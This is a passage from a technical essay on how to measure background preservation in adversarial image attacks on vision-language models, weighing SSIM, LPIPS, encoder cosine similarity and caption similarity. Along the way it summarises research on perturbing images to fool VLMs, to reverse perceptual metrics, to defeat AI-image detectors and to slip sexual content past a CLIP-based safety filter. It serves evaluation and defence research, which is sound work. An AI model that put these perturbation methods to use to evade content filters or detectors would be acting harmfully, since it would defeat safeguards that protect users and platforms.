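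Resizing an image also changes its LPIPS score. The network's filters cover a fixed number of pixels, so shrinking an image removes fine noise before the early layers can respond to it and lets each filter cover larger objects. LPIPS also averages over all positions in a layer, which dilutes damage to a small area much as SSIM does.

Papers also report the scores on different scales. *One Evaluation Is Enough* (2026), an image-editing paper, multiplies LPIPS by 1,000 and SSIM by 100, so its "64.12" is an LPIPS of 0.064. *SR-Edit* (2026), another editing paper, multiplies LPIPS by 100.

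### Scoring only the pixels outside the target region

A whole-image score mixes changes to the target region with changes to the rest of the image. Image editing has a similar problem, since someone who wants to turn a red car blue also wants the street behind it to stay the same.

Many of them use PIE-Bench, which *Vision-guided and Mask-enhanced Adaptive Denoising for Prompt-based Image Editing* (2024) describes as 700 images covering ten types of edit. Each image comes with a hand-drawn mask of the area to be edited, and everything outside the mask counts as background. Researchers compute SSIM, LPIPS, MSE and PSNR (MSE on a logarithmic scale) for the background alone. *Edit the Bits, Diff the Codes* (2026) still follows this protocol.

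Adapting this to attacks is simple in principle, because papers on selective attacks already mark a target region. A reader could then see whether a whole-image SSIM of 0.89 came from a smeared target or from noise in the surroundings. But papers can measure "outside the region" in different ways. *PixLens* (2024), which proposes an editing benchmark, notes that researchers haven't agreed on how best to score backgrounds in masked images.

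Blacking out the target region in both images and then scoring the whole picture makes the background look better preserved than it is, because the blacked-out pixels match perfectly and still count in the average. The target boxes in the VIP study covered about 62% of the image on LLaVA, so a background with a true SSIM of 0.80 would score 0.62 × 1 + 0.38 × 0.80, or 0.92. PSNR would rise by about 4 decibels for the same reason. The error grows with the size of the target, and averaging over only the background pixels removes it.

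The edge of the mask causes a separate problem for SSIM, because an 11-by-11 window centred just outside the target region still covers part of it. If researchers compute the SSIM map on the full images and average only the windows centred outside the target, damage to the target lowers the background score.

Blacking out the region first has the opposite effect. If a window is half black and half flat sky with a brightness of 120 and a variance of 4, the jump from black to sky gives the window a variance of about 3,600 in both images. The noise of variance 9 that lowered the score to 0.88 in open sky now gives 0.999, because the artificial edge accounts for nearly all of the window's variance and is identical in both images.

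Leaving out every window that touches the target region avoids both effects, but it also excludes a strip 5 pixels wide around the region. For a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 60 high, the strip contains 900 pixels, three-quarters as many as the pedestrian, and it may hold the content most at risk from the attack. Researchers could report results for the strip separately.

LPIPS is harder to restrict to the background. Each position in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the picture, so averaging only over positions outside the target region still includes some information from the target. Blacking out the region removes the target's pixels but adds an artificial edge that the network processes.

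Some images have no usable background. In *One Evaluation Is Enough*, only 556 of PIE-Bench's 700 cases had a valid one. The same could happen in an attack study when the target object fills the frame, and the paper should then report how many images its background score covers.

Researchers also disagree about what a background score should reward. *CannyEdit* (2025) introduces an editing method that had lower background scores than a rival, KV-Edit. The paper argues that the metrics tend to penalise its method's more natural and complete results. This argument favours its own method, but it is reasonable for editing, where adding a lamp to a room should change the light on the wall. It is much weaker for adversarial images, where any visible change to the background is undesirable.

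### An untouched background that a model misreads

If an attack changes only pixels inside the target region, every background pixel is identical in the two images, so a correctly masked MSE is 0 and a correctly masked SSIM is 1. The researchers could report perfect background preservation without running any model.

The VLM could still describe the background incorrectly, for example by leaving out the traffic light and the cars, because its attention layers can carry changes in the pedestrian's pixels into the embeddings for the rest of the image. SSIM and LPIPS would be the same however accurate the caption was, because neither uses the caption as an input.

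PRM came close to this on BLIP2-T5, where it badly damaged the captions while leaving the images almost unchanged. LPIPS uses a neural network, but that network (AlexNet or VGG) is not the model under attack, and an attack on a CLIP encoder may affect it very little.

A poor SSIM or LPIPS score is evidence that the picture is visibly damaged, but it doesn't show that a model can no longer recognize the background.

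### Attacks on the measures themselves

LPIPS relies on neural networks, and small calculated changes can mislead them too. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested how easily such changes could reverse a metric's ranking of two images. They took 12,227 examples from the data collected for LPIPS, each with an original patch and two distorted versions, and kept only those where all participants had chosen the same version as closer to the original. They then altered the version the metric rated closer until the metric rated it further away.

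The main attack changed pixels in small steps along the gradient, with a limit of just under 4/255. A second attack changed a single pixel and needed only the metric's scores. The table covers the examples where the metric's results originally matched people's judgments. DISTS, a later metric, compares structure and texture in neural-network features and tolerates small shifts.

| Metric | Examples | Reversed by small changes to many pixels | Reversed by changing one pixel |
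|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pixel distance | 9,750 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 9,883 | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 11,303 | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 10,976 | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 11,158 | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS initially matched people's choices more often than SSIM did, but its rankings were easier to reverse. The patches were only 64 by 64 pixels, which may make a single pixel matter more than it would in a full photograph. Ghildyal and Liu judged by eye that the changes were imperceptible, without running a new study with participants.

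These attacks made an image's LPIPS score worse than people would judge the image to be. An image might therefore have a high LPIPS even though people would find it unchanged. The experiment doesn't show how easily someone could do the opposite and keep LPIPS low despite visible damage, which would be more useful to a researcher who wanted to exaggerate how well an attack preserves the picture.

Attacks on VLMs don't usually target LPIPS, but changes made for one network may disturb another by accident. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 altered images using LPIPS with AlexNet and tested them on other metrics. The strongest version, which shifted pixels slightly as well as changing their values, reversed 26% of SSIM's correct rankings and 43% of those by LPIPS with VGG. It reversed 13% of those by the AlexNet version of ST-LPIPS, which the same researchers had designed to tolerate small shifts.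 Changes made for a CLIP encoder could plausibly inflate LPIPS too, though this experiment didn't test that.

In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) tried to make the metric itself more robust through adversarial training, a standard defence for image classifiers. They refitted the LPIPS weights, and at every training step they altered one of the distorted patches with the small change that most harmed the metric's prediction.

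In their most striking result, an attack designed to maximize LPIPS pushed it above 0.5 for nearly every image in a set of ImageNet photographs, with pixel changes of at most 0.05. Earlier work had treated 0.5 as the level at which people can see a difference, yet the researchers describe these changes as nearly imperceptible. R-LPIPS gave the same images very low scores, and stayed well below 0.5 even when the attack targeted it directly. But new weights can change the scale of the distances, and the paper doesn't show that a score of 0.5 represents the same visible difference on both metrics.

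Measuring agreement with people's choices avoids the problem of scale, and R-LPIPS made only modest gains on this measure. When an attack with a budget of 8/255 altered the first of the two distorted patches, R-LPIPS agreed with people 1 to 5 percentage points more often than LPIPS on five types of distortion, and slightly less often on the sixth. On patches distorted by neural networks, for example, the attack cut LPIPS's agreement from 83.5% to 70.0% and R-LPIPS's from 83.0% to 75.2%. On unattacked patches with traditional distortions such as noise and blur, the new weights lowered agreement from 74.6% to 70.9%.

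LPIPS was still easy to exploit in 2026. Demchenko and colleagues attacked three detectors of AI-generated images that rely on it. Each detector uses an image generator's autoencoder to compress and rebuild an image, then measures the LPIPS distance between the original and the rebuilt version. A small distance suggests that the generator made the image. With changes of 3/255 or 4/255, the attacks increased that distance enough to make the detectors no better than guessing. The attacks also targeted the autoencoder, so the result isn't due to LPIPS alone. But one of the two attacks used LPIPS as its loss, and it became considerably weaker when MSE replaced LPIPS.

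### When SSIM and LPIPS disagree

Demchenko and colleagues also used SSIM and LPIPS to check how visible their changes were. At 3/255, both attacks had an SSIM of about 0.96, so they were about equally visible by that measure. But the attack that used LPIPS as its loss had an LPIPS of about 0.38, which indicates over 50% more change than the roughly 0.24 for the attack on the autoencoder's internal representation.

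The researchers conclude that the attack with the higher LPIPS is more noticeable. That may be right, because fine patterns in textured areas barely lower SSIM but can still change the features that LPIPS compares. However, this attack was designed to increase an LPIPS distance, though to the rebuilt image rather than the clean one, so it may have found changes that strongly affect the LPIPS network but that people hardly notice. People would have to look at the images to settle which explanation is right, because the reliability of LPIPS is itself in question.

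In the same experiment, JPEG compression left significant artefacts but had lower LPIPS values than the attacks. A low LPIPS therefore does not guarantee a clean-looking picture either.

A disagreement about colour has a clearer cause. *Anti-I2V* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to protect photographs of people from being turned into fake videos. The method converts a photograph to a colour space that separates lightness from colour, and changes the two colour channels. It then changes the broad, slowly varying patterns in the picture. The researchers compared it with five other protections, all with the same budget of 16/255.

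| Protection | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| SDS− | 0.86 | 0.192 |
| SDS+ | 0.84 | 0.206 |
| AdvDM | 0.84 | 0.205 |
| VGMShield | 0.84 | 0.191 |
| MIST | 0.82 | 0.271 |
| Anti-I2V | 0.80 | 0.200 |

Anti-I2V has the worst SSIM of the six protections and the third-best LPIPS. Vu and colleagues argue that people notice changes in colour less easily than changes in lightness, but that colour changes still alter the red, green and blue values from which SSIM was computed. On this view, SSIM overstates how visible Anti-I2V's changes are. The explanation fits the formula, and they could have tested it by computing SSIM on luminance alone, which should raise the score much more for Anti-I2V than for the other protections.

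The LPIPS ranking only weakly supports the paper's argument. Five of the six methods score between 0.191 and 0.206, so third place barely differs from fifth. The method's objective also contains an LPIPS term, so the score isn't an independent check on the method. The comparison includes no ratings from viewers, although the argument is about what viewers notice.

Disagreements like these also occur when researchers score only the background. In the PIE-Bench results of *One Evaluation Is Enough*, the editor SNR-Edit, running on the FLUX image generator, had a slightly better background SSIM than the editor TurboEdit (0.777 against 0.751) but a worse background LPIPS, almost twice as high (0.205 against 0.109). With only one of the two measures, which editor ranked higher would have depended on the measure chosen.

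## Cosine similarity of image-encoder features

Unlike SSIM and LPIPS, image-encoder similarity uses part of the attacked VLM, its image encoder. Researchers run the clean and adversarial images through the encoder and compute the cosine similarity of the resulting embeddings.

The measure needs only two passes through the encoder and a little arithmetic, and nobody has to label objects or write questions. It uses features computed before the language model generates a caption, so it can in principle detect the loss of a traffic light that appears in neither caption.

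On images without adversarial changes, the cosine matches human judgment fairly well. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used NIGHTS, a set of synthetic images for which people had chosen which of two pictures was more like a reference. The pictures differ in, for example, pose, object shape and the number of items. The cosine from plain CLIP models matched people's choices 82% to 87% of the time, and the cosine from DINO, an encoder trained on images without captions, matched them 90% of the time.

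### Which embeddings to compare

The cosine compares two embeddings, but an encoder produces hundreds for each image. LLaVA 1.5's encoder cuts a 336 by 336 pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, which gives 576 patch embeddings and a CLS token at every layer. Researchers must choose among these before computing a cosine, and they often don't report their choice.

Researchers can compare the two images' CLS tokens, since each token summarizes its image. They can also pool each image's patch embeddings by averaging them, then compare the two averages. A third method compares each patch with the patch at the same position in the other image and averages the 576 cosines.

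Pooling can hide changes that a patch-by-patch comparison detects. Suppose the patch over the traffic light has the embedding (1, 0), the patch over a car has (0, 1), and the attack swaps them. The average is (0.5, 0.5) before and after, so the pooled similarity is 1, but the similarity between each patch's original and new embeddings is 0. Pooling also gives longer embeddings more weight. An embedding ten times as long as the others contributes ten times as much to the average, whereas a patch-by-patch comparison weights every patch equally.

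The choice of layer also matters, because embeddings become less local and more abstract with depth. After the last layer, CLIP multiplies the CLS embedding by a matrix that maps it into the space shared with text. This projection, which is separate from the VLM's projector, can change the angle between two embeddings. For example, a matrix that halves the second coordinate would turn (1, 0) and (1, 1), with a cosine of 0.71, into (1, 0) and (1, 0.5), with a cosine of 0.89.

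Only some versions of the measure examine what the language model receives. LLaVA 1.5 normally passes on the patch embeddings from the encoder's second-to-last layer and drops the CLS token, so a cosine between projected CLS tokens compares features that its language model never receives. In BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, a module called the Q-Former condenses the encoder's output into a small, fixed number of embeddings for the language model, so even a patch-by-patch score compares features from before that step.

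Brachemi Meftah and colleagues say they extract "high-level features" with the VLM's encoder, but they don't name the token, the pooling or the layer. Readers therefore can't tell whether their scores describe a summary of the picture or its separate parts. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) warn in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* that the cosine between sentence embeddings also depends on the encoder, pooling method, layer and normalization.

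### Why the ideal score is not 1

Suppose the embedding of a photograph is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of length 2 for the target object and one of length 1 for the background. The clean embedding is then (2, 1). An attack that hides the target perfectly and leaves the background alone produces (0, 1), while one that destroys the background and leaves the target alone produces (2, 0).

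The clean embedding has length √5. The first attack, which does exactly what its designer wanted, scores 1/√5, or 0.447. That is half the score of the second attack, which does the opposite and scores 2/√5, or 0.894.

Other outcomes in the same example are no easier to read. A third number is needed when the attack introduces new content.

| Outcome | Adversarial embedding | Cosine with the clean image |
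|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | (2, 1) | 1 |
| Target half hidden, background intact | (1, 1) | 0.949 |
| Background destroyed, target intact | (2, 0) | 0.894 |
| Target replaced by something related, background intact | (1.6, 1, 1.2) | 0.84 |
| Target hidden, background intact | (0, 1) | 0.447 |
| Target hidden, background at half strength | (0, 0.5) | 0.447 |
| Target replaced by something unrelated, background intact | (0, 1, 2) | 0.2 |

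The two rows at 0.447 have the same score because cosine similarity ignores vector length. Once the target is gone, the background part can shrink almost to nothing without changing the score. Partly hiding the target scores far better than hiding it completely, and replacing a hen with another bird scores better than removing it.

If the target part has length T and the background part has length B, perfect concealment scores B / √(T² + B²). With a small target (T = 0.5, B = 2), hiding the target scores 0.970 and destroying the background scores 0.243, so the measure ranks the two attacks correctly. When the parts are equal, both attacks score 0.707. The ideal score therefore varies between photographs, and a test-set average combines scores that have different ideals. In the VIP experiments, target boxes cover about 62% of the image, so many photographs are likely to fall in the range where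 a higher score can mean a worse result. Researchers could find the ideal score for each photograph by encoding a version without the target.

Real encoders follow this addition only roughly. In its favour, *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports a related effect, which it calls superposition, in which an image's embedding moves further from the label of any one object as the number of objects grows. With more than six to eight objects, images of random noise were about as close to those labels as the real images were. A sum of equal perpendicular parts behaves similarly, because its cosine with any one part is 0.5 when there are four parts and 0.35 when there are eight.

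A drawback of this measure is that CLIP doesn't fully separate the objects in an image. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) examines which regions CLIP used to recognize an object. To recognize a boat, CLIP also used the surroundings, and to recognize a cat, it also used a dog in the same picture. The paper concludes that CLIP starts from the most prominent object and encodes its context along with it. Hiding a boat could therefore change how the encoder represents the harbour, even if the attack left the harbour unchanged.

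### Scores for unrelated images

Two unrelated pictures can't be assumed to score near 0, because image embeddings don't point in random directions. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space usually have a cosine within about 0.05 of 0.

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) embedded 5,000 image–caption pairs from COCO and computed the cosine similarity between every two images. With CLIP's vision transformer, the average was 0.47 and the lowest was 0.05. With a ResNet trained to classify ImageNet photographs, the average was 0.56 and the lowest was 0.23. A ResNet with random weights gave an average of 0.99.

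The embeddings sit in a narrow cone. Liang and colleagues trace this to the nonlinear steps between a network's layers, such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. They prove that a random layer followed by ReLU very probably raises the cosine between two inputs, provided the layer is wide and the inputs don't already point in almost the same direction. The effect repeats with each added layer.

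Their main subject was a different gap, between CLIP's image embeddings and its text embeddings. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) recounts other causes that researchers have since proposed for that gap, including the training loss, insufficient training and biased training data. The dispute over causes doesn't affect the measured similarity between images. Because of the gap, though, a cosine between two pictures is on a different scale from a cosine between a picture and a word.

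A shared direction makes the toy scores even harder to interpret. If every image's feature vector also contains the same third part, of length 2.1, two photographs with nothing else in common score 0.47. Perfect concealment then scores 0.76, and destroying the background scores 0.95. An attack that removes both the target and the background, leaving only the shared part, scores 0.68, which is 0.08 below perfect concealment. A reader who saw 0.68 in a paper could easily mistake it for moderate preservation.

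Subtracting the average embedding of many images before taking the cosine would remove most of the shared part. In the example, this would bring the two scores back to 0.447 and 0.894. The average should come from photographs like those in the test, because two street scenes usually have more in common than a street scene and a bowl of fruit.

VIP's score of 0.480 on LLaVA is close to the average of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found for unrelated photographs. The two studies used different versions of CLIP and may have compared different embeddings, so the closeness of these numbers doesn't show that VIP left nothing recognizable. The score is hard to interpret unless the same study also reports one for unrelated images.

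### Different pictures with nearly identical embeddings

Images that look clearly different can also score close to 1. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large set of web images, for pairs like this in CLIP. It kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, a later version of DINO, and called them "CLIP-blind pairs".

The researchers built a test from 150 such pairs, with 300 simple questions, such as which way a dog is facing. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. A VLM got credit for a pair only if it answered correctly for both images, which would happen a quarter of the time by guessing. All the models the researchers tried in late 2023, except GPT-4V and Gemini, did worse than guessing.

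The researchers sorted the differences into nine types, including the number of objects, their position, the viewpoint and the presence of a particular feature. Larger CLIP models and more training data helped with only two of the nine: colour and appearance, and the state of an object. Many of the other types matter for background preservation. For example, if an attack made an encoder represent one waiting car instead of two, the cosine might hardly change.

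The researchers picked these extreme pairs out of very large collections. The pairs show that two images can score above 0.95 despite an obvious difference, but they don't show how often this happens in adversarial images.

A high score on such a pair may still be informative about the attacked model. LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP-type encoders, tended to fail on the same types of difference as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7. If a model can't tell one car from two, an attack that changes the number of cars removes little information the model could have used. Another VLM or a person might notice the change immediately.

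### Large and central objects count for more

*CLIP Under the Microscope* (Abbasi, Nazari et al., 2025) measured how much each object contributes to an image's embedding. The researchers rendered scenes with 3D software to control the number and size of the objects. In one test, each scene had one large object and three small ones. They compared the scene's embedding with those of pictures of single objects, and recorded which of the scene's four objects came closest.

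If size made no difference, the large object would come closest 25% of the time. Across seven CLIP-type models, it came closest 60% to 87% of the time. On real photographs from COCO, with single-object pictures from another dataset, the range was 37% to 44%. The bias is therefore still present in real photographs, but much weaker.

The researchers attribute this bias toward large objects to the number of image patches such objects cover, and found that large objects also receive more total attention from the CLS token. The similarity score drops when an attack hides a large target, even if the rest of the image survives, but it may barely change when the attack removes a small background object.

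An object's position in the image also affects accuracy. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed models photographs of an object on, under or beside a piece of furniture and had them choose between four descriptions: the object, the furniture, both, or something else. All 17 models were less accurate when the object was away from the centre. The accuracy of ViT-B/32, one of OpenAI's original CLIP models, fell from 62.9% to 31.9%. The larger ViT-L/14 had the smallest drop, from 94.2% to 76.7%. Object size could have differed between these photographs, so the researchers also pasted objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds, and accuracy was still lower away from the centre.

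To find out where the information went, Chew and colleagues broke image embeddings down into weighted sums of word embeddings. "Dog" was among the top words when a dog was in the middle of the picture, but not when it was at the edge. In another picture, the CLS token attended mainly to a table, while patch embeddings still attended to a bottle and a socket. The encoder had registered these outlying objects, but they were missing from the CLS token's summary of the image.

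This bias is a problem for measuring background preservation. Photographers tend to centre their subject, so the target is often in the middle and the background around the edge. If the CLS token doesn't represent the traffic light at the edge of the clean image, the cosine can't show that an attack has removed it.

Classifiers that take embeddings as input also do better with patches than with the CLS token. *Interpreting the structure of multi-object representations in vision encoders* (2024) tested how well objects could be identified from an encoder's final layer. For objects that the model's caption left out, accuracy was 87% from the CLS token and 93% from the average of the object's own patches. Objects that the caption mentioned were almost always identifiable from either. A CLS score may therefore be weakest on the same content that a caption comparison misses.

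Crowded scenes add to the difficulty. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) tested whether a classifier could recover a particular object's attributes from CLIP's embedding of an image of simple rendered shapes. Accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many. That is still well above chance, but details such as which car is red will only slightly affect the cosine.

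### Scores from the attacked encoder

Researchers often compute the similarity with the same encoder they used to create the attack. An attack that includes this cosine in its loss can directly lower the score, as PRM does, or raise it. An attacker who added a loss term to keep the CLS token close to that of the clean image would get a high score, perhaps without preserving much of the background.

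Croce and colleagues showed that two images can have a high cosine similarity without sharing recognizable content. They started with a plain grey image and repeatedly changed its pixels to bring its embedding closer to that of a photograph. With an ordinary CLIP model, the result was noise.

Small changes to a real photograph can make its CLIP embedding resemble those of the wrong images. In one experiment, a simple filter for sexual content compared a picture's CLIP embedding with those of 1,500 labelled pictures and gave it the label of the closest match. It correctly flagged 91.6% of unsafe pictures. After each picture was changed by at most 8/255 to raise its cosine similarity with a few safe ones, the filter flagged only 4.2% and labelled 89.0% as safe, although the pictures looked much the same.

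VIP's loss doesn't include the cosine similarity, so VIP doesn't optimize the score directly. But its changes act on that encoder's attention weights and value vectors, and may shift the encoder's embeddings in ways that have little to do with visible content.

A study of what content LLaVA can still detect has to examine LLaVA's own encoder, even though it is the one under attack, because the changes may affect another encoder quite differently. But a high cosine similarity from that encoder doesn't by itself prove that the content is intact, because an optimizer can raise the score without preserving the content.

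### Comparing only the patches outside the target

The most direct fix is to compare patch embeddings in the final layers as before, but average only over patches outside the target region. If each of those embeddings encoded only its own part of the image, perfect concealment would score 1 and any damage to the background would lower the score. For LLaVA, the score would also use the same kind of embedding that the language model receives.

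However, patch embeddings also describe more than their own part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large, well-trained encoders use some patches with redundant content to store information about the whole image. The embeddings of these patches have unusually large norms. A classifier identified the subject of the image much more accurately from one of these embeddings than from an ordinary one, but some information about the patch's own content was lost. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes such patches as typical of uniform backgrounds.

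A patch of empty sky may therefore hold information about the pedestrian below it. When an attack hides the pedestrian, the sky's embedding should change, even though the sky is as visible to the model as before. Suppose a background patch has the embedding (0.5, 1), where the first component represents the target and the second represents the background. Perfect concealment produces (0, 1) and scores 0.894, while destroying the background produces (0.5, 0) and scores 0.447. The two attacks are now ranked correctly, but even perfect concealment scores below 1.

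Encoder designers have tried to move this global information elsewhere. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* added spare tokens, called registers, where the encoder can store it during training. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* achieves a similar effect in existing encoders by redirecting the output of a few neurons into an extra token. An encoder with registers should give cleaner background scores, but two later papers suggest problems remain. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) suggests that the CLS token may draw on registers instead of patches, so that it no longer matches the patches. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) notes that registers may not be enough for very large encoders such as DINOv3.

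Using an earlier layer reduces the mixing, because patches there attend mostly to their own surroundings. But an earlier layer is further from what the language model receives, so its features won't reflect damage that arises in later layers.

Another approach is to cover the target with grey in both images before encoding them. The target's pixels then can't influence the background patches, although its outline still can. But if an attack changes only the target region, the two covered images are identical and score exactly 1, even if the uncovered adversarial image makes the VLM miss the traffic light. Masking the patches after encoding detects this kind of damage, but it lets the target influence the score somewhat.

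Small objects have little effect on the average patch similarity, as with SSIM. If 500 patches lie outside the target and the similarity of one drops from 1 to 0, the average falls by 0.002. Reporting a separate score for the patches of each background object would make the loss visible.

### Independent and adversarially trained encoders

Measuring similarity with an encoder that played no part in the attack avoids scoring the images with the same model used to create them. DINO is a natural choice because it was trained without captions, and *Eyes Wide Shut?* used its successor, DINOv2, to find visual differences that CLIP missed.

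The ideal score is also different with an independent encoder such as DINO. If the perturbation affects only the attacked model, DINO's features should still reflect the pedestrian and everything else in the picture, so the ideal score is close to 1. A high score then means that the picture still contains its original visual content, but the score would be just as high if the attacked VLM described a snowy field.

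An independent encoder can still be easy to fool. Croce and colleagues altered the reference images in NIGHTS and in BAPPS, the set of small distorted patches used to develop LPIPS, by at most 4/255 to make each encoder's similarity scores disagree with human judgments. They also fine-tuned the encoders with two adversarial training methods, FARE and TeCoA. FARE searches for the small change that moves an image's embedding furthest from its original value, then trains the encoder to keep the changed image's embedding close to that value. TeCoA trains the encoder to assign the correct ImageNet label despite such changes.

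The table shows how often each encoder's choice matched people's.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, unaltered | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, unaltered | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |

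Adversarial training improved agreement with people on both collections, even though it usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat. The gain under attack was large on NIGHTS, where the images differ in content, but the attack still reversed most choices on BAPPS, where they differ in blur, noise and similar faults. R-LPIPS, the adversarially trained version of LPIPS, agreed with people on only 16.2% of the attacked NIGHTS examples.

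These attacks targeted the encoder that produced the score. An adversarially trained CLIP should more easily withstand changes made for a different encoder, so it looks like a sensible check on visual preservation. It is less suitable for checking what the attacked VLM perceives. It was trained to ignore small adversarial changes, so it should give a high score to an image that looks unchanged to people but ruins the VLM's caption. The training also covered only changes of up to 4/255, and some attacks make much larger ones. NIGHTS and BAPPS test only which of two pictures is closer to a reference image, so researchers can't use either to work out what a score of 0.8 means.

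### Segmenting an object before comparing it

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (September 2026), Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues combined an independent encoder with segmentation. They wanted to fool an image classifier while keeping the main subject of a picture intact, so they added a second, less prominent object (the "carrier") to the background so that the attack could make many of its changes there. Their measure therefore scores the subject rather than the background.

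It works as follows:

1. SAM3, a segmentation model, finds the subject in the clean and adversarial images from the same text prompt.
2. Both images are cropped to one box that contains both outlines, with a 10% margin.
3. Grey replaces everything outside the subject's outline in each crop.
4. DINOv3 encodes both crops, and the score is the cosine between their CLS tokens.

Jiang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 classifier to guide the attack and measured similarity with DINO, which was not part of the attack's loss. In a test with strong attacks, the version without a carrier had a similarity of 0.793, and two versions with carriers had 0.935 and 0.981. All three fooled the classifier every time, so the higher similarities don't come from weaker attacks.

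Other comparisons in the paper do have that problem. One version of the method had the highest similarity, about 0.996, but fooled the classifier in only 28% to 74% of cases, depending on the carrier. It also blends the source image back into the subject's region at every step, which accounts for much of the similarity.

Missing detections can also distort the averages, because the score exists only if SAM3 finds the subject in both images. In the strong-attack test, it did so for just 51% of the pairs from NatADiff, a rival method, and NatADiff's average of 0.746 covers only those. This leaves out pairs in which the subject had become unrecognizable, which probably makes NatADiff look better than it is. Jiang and colleagues report the share of pairs behind each average.

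Researchers could adapt the procedure to background preservation by treating each background object as a subject in turn. The traffic light and the two cars would each get their own crop and score. Cropping would make the traffic light fill most of the frame, which would largely remove the bias towards large and central objects. For attacks that change only pixel values, nothing moves, so researchers could segment the clean image once and use the same outlines for both pictures, which would avoid missed detections.

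Such scores would need their own baseline, such as the score between crops of two different cars, because the shared grey surroundings and similar outlines would raise the cosine. They would also reflect how DINOv3 encodes isolated objects, while the attacked VLM processes the whole street image at once.

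## Comparing captions with sentence embeddings

Caption similarity is the cosine similarity between a sentence encoder's embeddings of the captions a VLM writes for the clean and adversarial images. It compares the VLM's final text, which image-encoder similarity can't do because it leaves out the language model.

### From picture to score

The prompt limits what the score can cover. *Beyond Random Starts* (Shahgir, Khan and colleagues, 2026), for example, asked VLMs for one sentence of no more than 20 words. A sentence that short can mention a pedestrian, two cars and a traffic light, but probably not also a parked van and a chained bicycle. If neither caption mentions the van, comparing them can't show whether it was lost, even if the image encoder had encoded it in the clean image.

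Longer captions cover more, but not in proportion to their length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) counted the separate factual claims in captions from different models. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 18 claims in about 5,200 characters, while InternVL3.5-4B averaged 13.3 claims in about 750. Qwen's captions were about seven times as long but contained only about a third more claims, partly because they opened with reasoning about the task.

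Decoding can add differences between captions that have nothing to do with the attack. When a VLM's words are chosen partly at random, its description of the same image can vary from run to run. Shahgir and colleagues used each model's recommended settings, which include some randomness, and a second run of one test moved their attack's success rate only from 53.4% to 53.2%. Chance differences largely cancel out in a success rate, but they lower the average caption similarity even when an attack has done nothing, because rewording can only pull a score below 1. Captioning the clean image several times would show by how much. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, but a tiny change in the image can still change an early word and the rest of the sentence with it.

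The sentence encoder splits each caption into word pieces (words or parts of words), computes an embedding for each, and pools them into one embedding for the caption. This embedding has the same number of entries whether the caption names one object or ten. Encoders also ignore text beyond a maximum length. The popular encoder all-mpnet-base-v2 has a default limit of 384 word pieces, so it would ignore much of a 5,200-character caption.

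Brachemi Meftah and colleagues scored their captions with SBERT, USE and MPNet, which have different origins:

- SBERT's developers started from the language model BERT and fine-tuned it on pairs of sentences. People had labelled each pair according to whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither.
- USE's developers trained it on several tasks at once, including predicting neighbouring sentences in a text and matching replies to messages.
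- MPNet's developers trained a language model to fill in hidden words. It needs further training before its sentence embeddings are useful for comparisons.

None of these tasks involves checking whether two descriptions list the same objects.

The names don't identify particular models either. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail et al., 2025) points out that SBERT is a technique, and that all-mpnet-base-v2 applies it to MPNet. If Brachemi Meftah and colleagues used that model or a similar one, their SBERT and MPNet scores come from closely related encoders. That would explain why the two scores never differ by more than 0.022 in the 12 combinations of attack and VLM in their main comparison, while USE and SBERT differ by up to 0.156. The agreement between SBERT and MPNet is therefore only weak confirmation that either score is right.

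Cosine similarity reduces all the differences between the captions to one number. A score of 0.8 doesn't show whether the attack removed the pedestrian, the VLM left out the traffic light, or only the phrasing changed.

### Captioning errors and scoring errors

Failing to detect the loss of the van is a captioning problem. Neither caption mentions the van, so a better sentence encoder wouldn't help. The researcher would have to ask the VLM about the van directly or use a prompt that produces more complete captions.

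If the clean caption mentions the traffic light and the adversarial caption doesn't, the captions contain evidence that the background content was not preserved. A similarity score close to 1 would then be the sentence encoder's error.

Encoders can also give a low similarity score to captions that describe the same scene. Suppose the clean caption is "A pedestrian crosses in front of two cars waiting at a red light" and the adversarial caption is "At a red signal, two vehicles have stopped for someone walking across". The second caption keeps all the content of the first but shares few words with it, so the encoder may score the pair as less similar than two captions that disagree about the facts.

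The simplest way to tell these problems apart is to read a sample of captions. Researchers can also test the encoder without images or a VLM by giving it pairs of sentences with known differences.

### How encoders respond to changed facts

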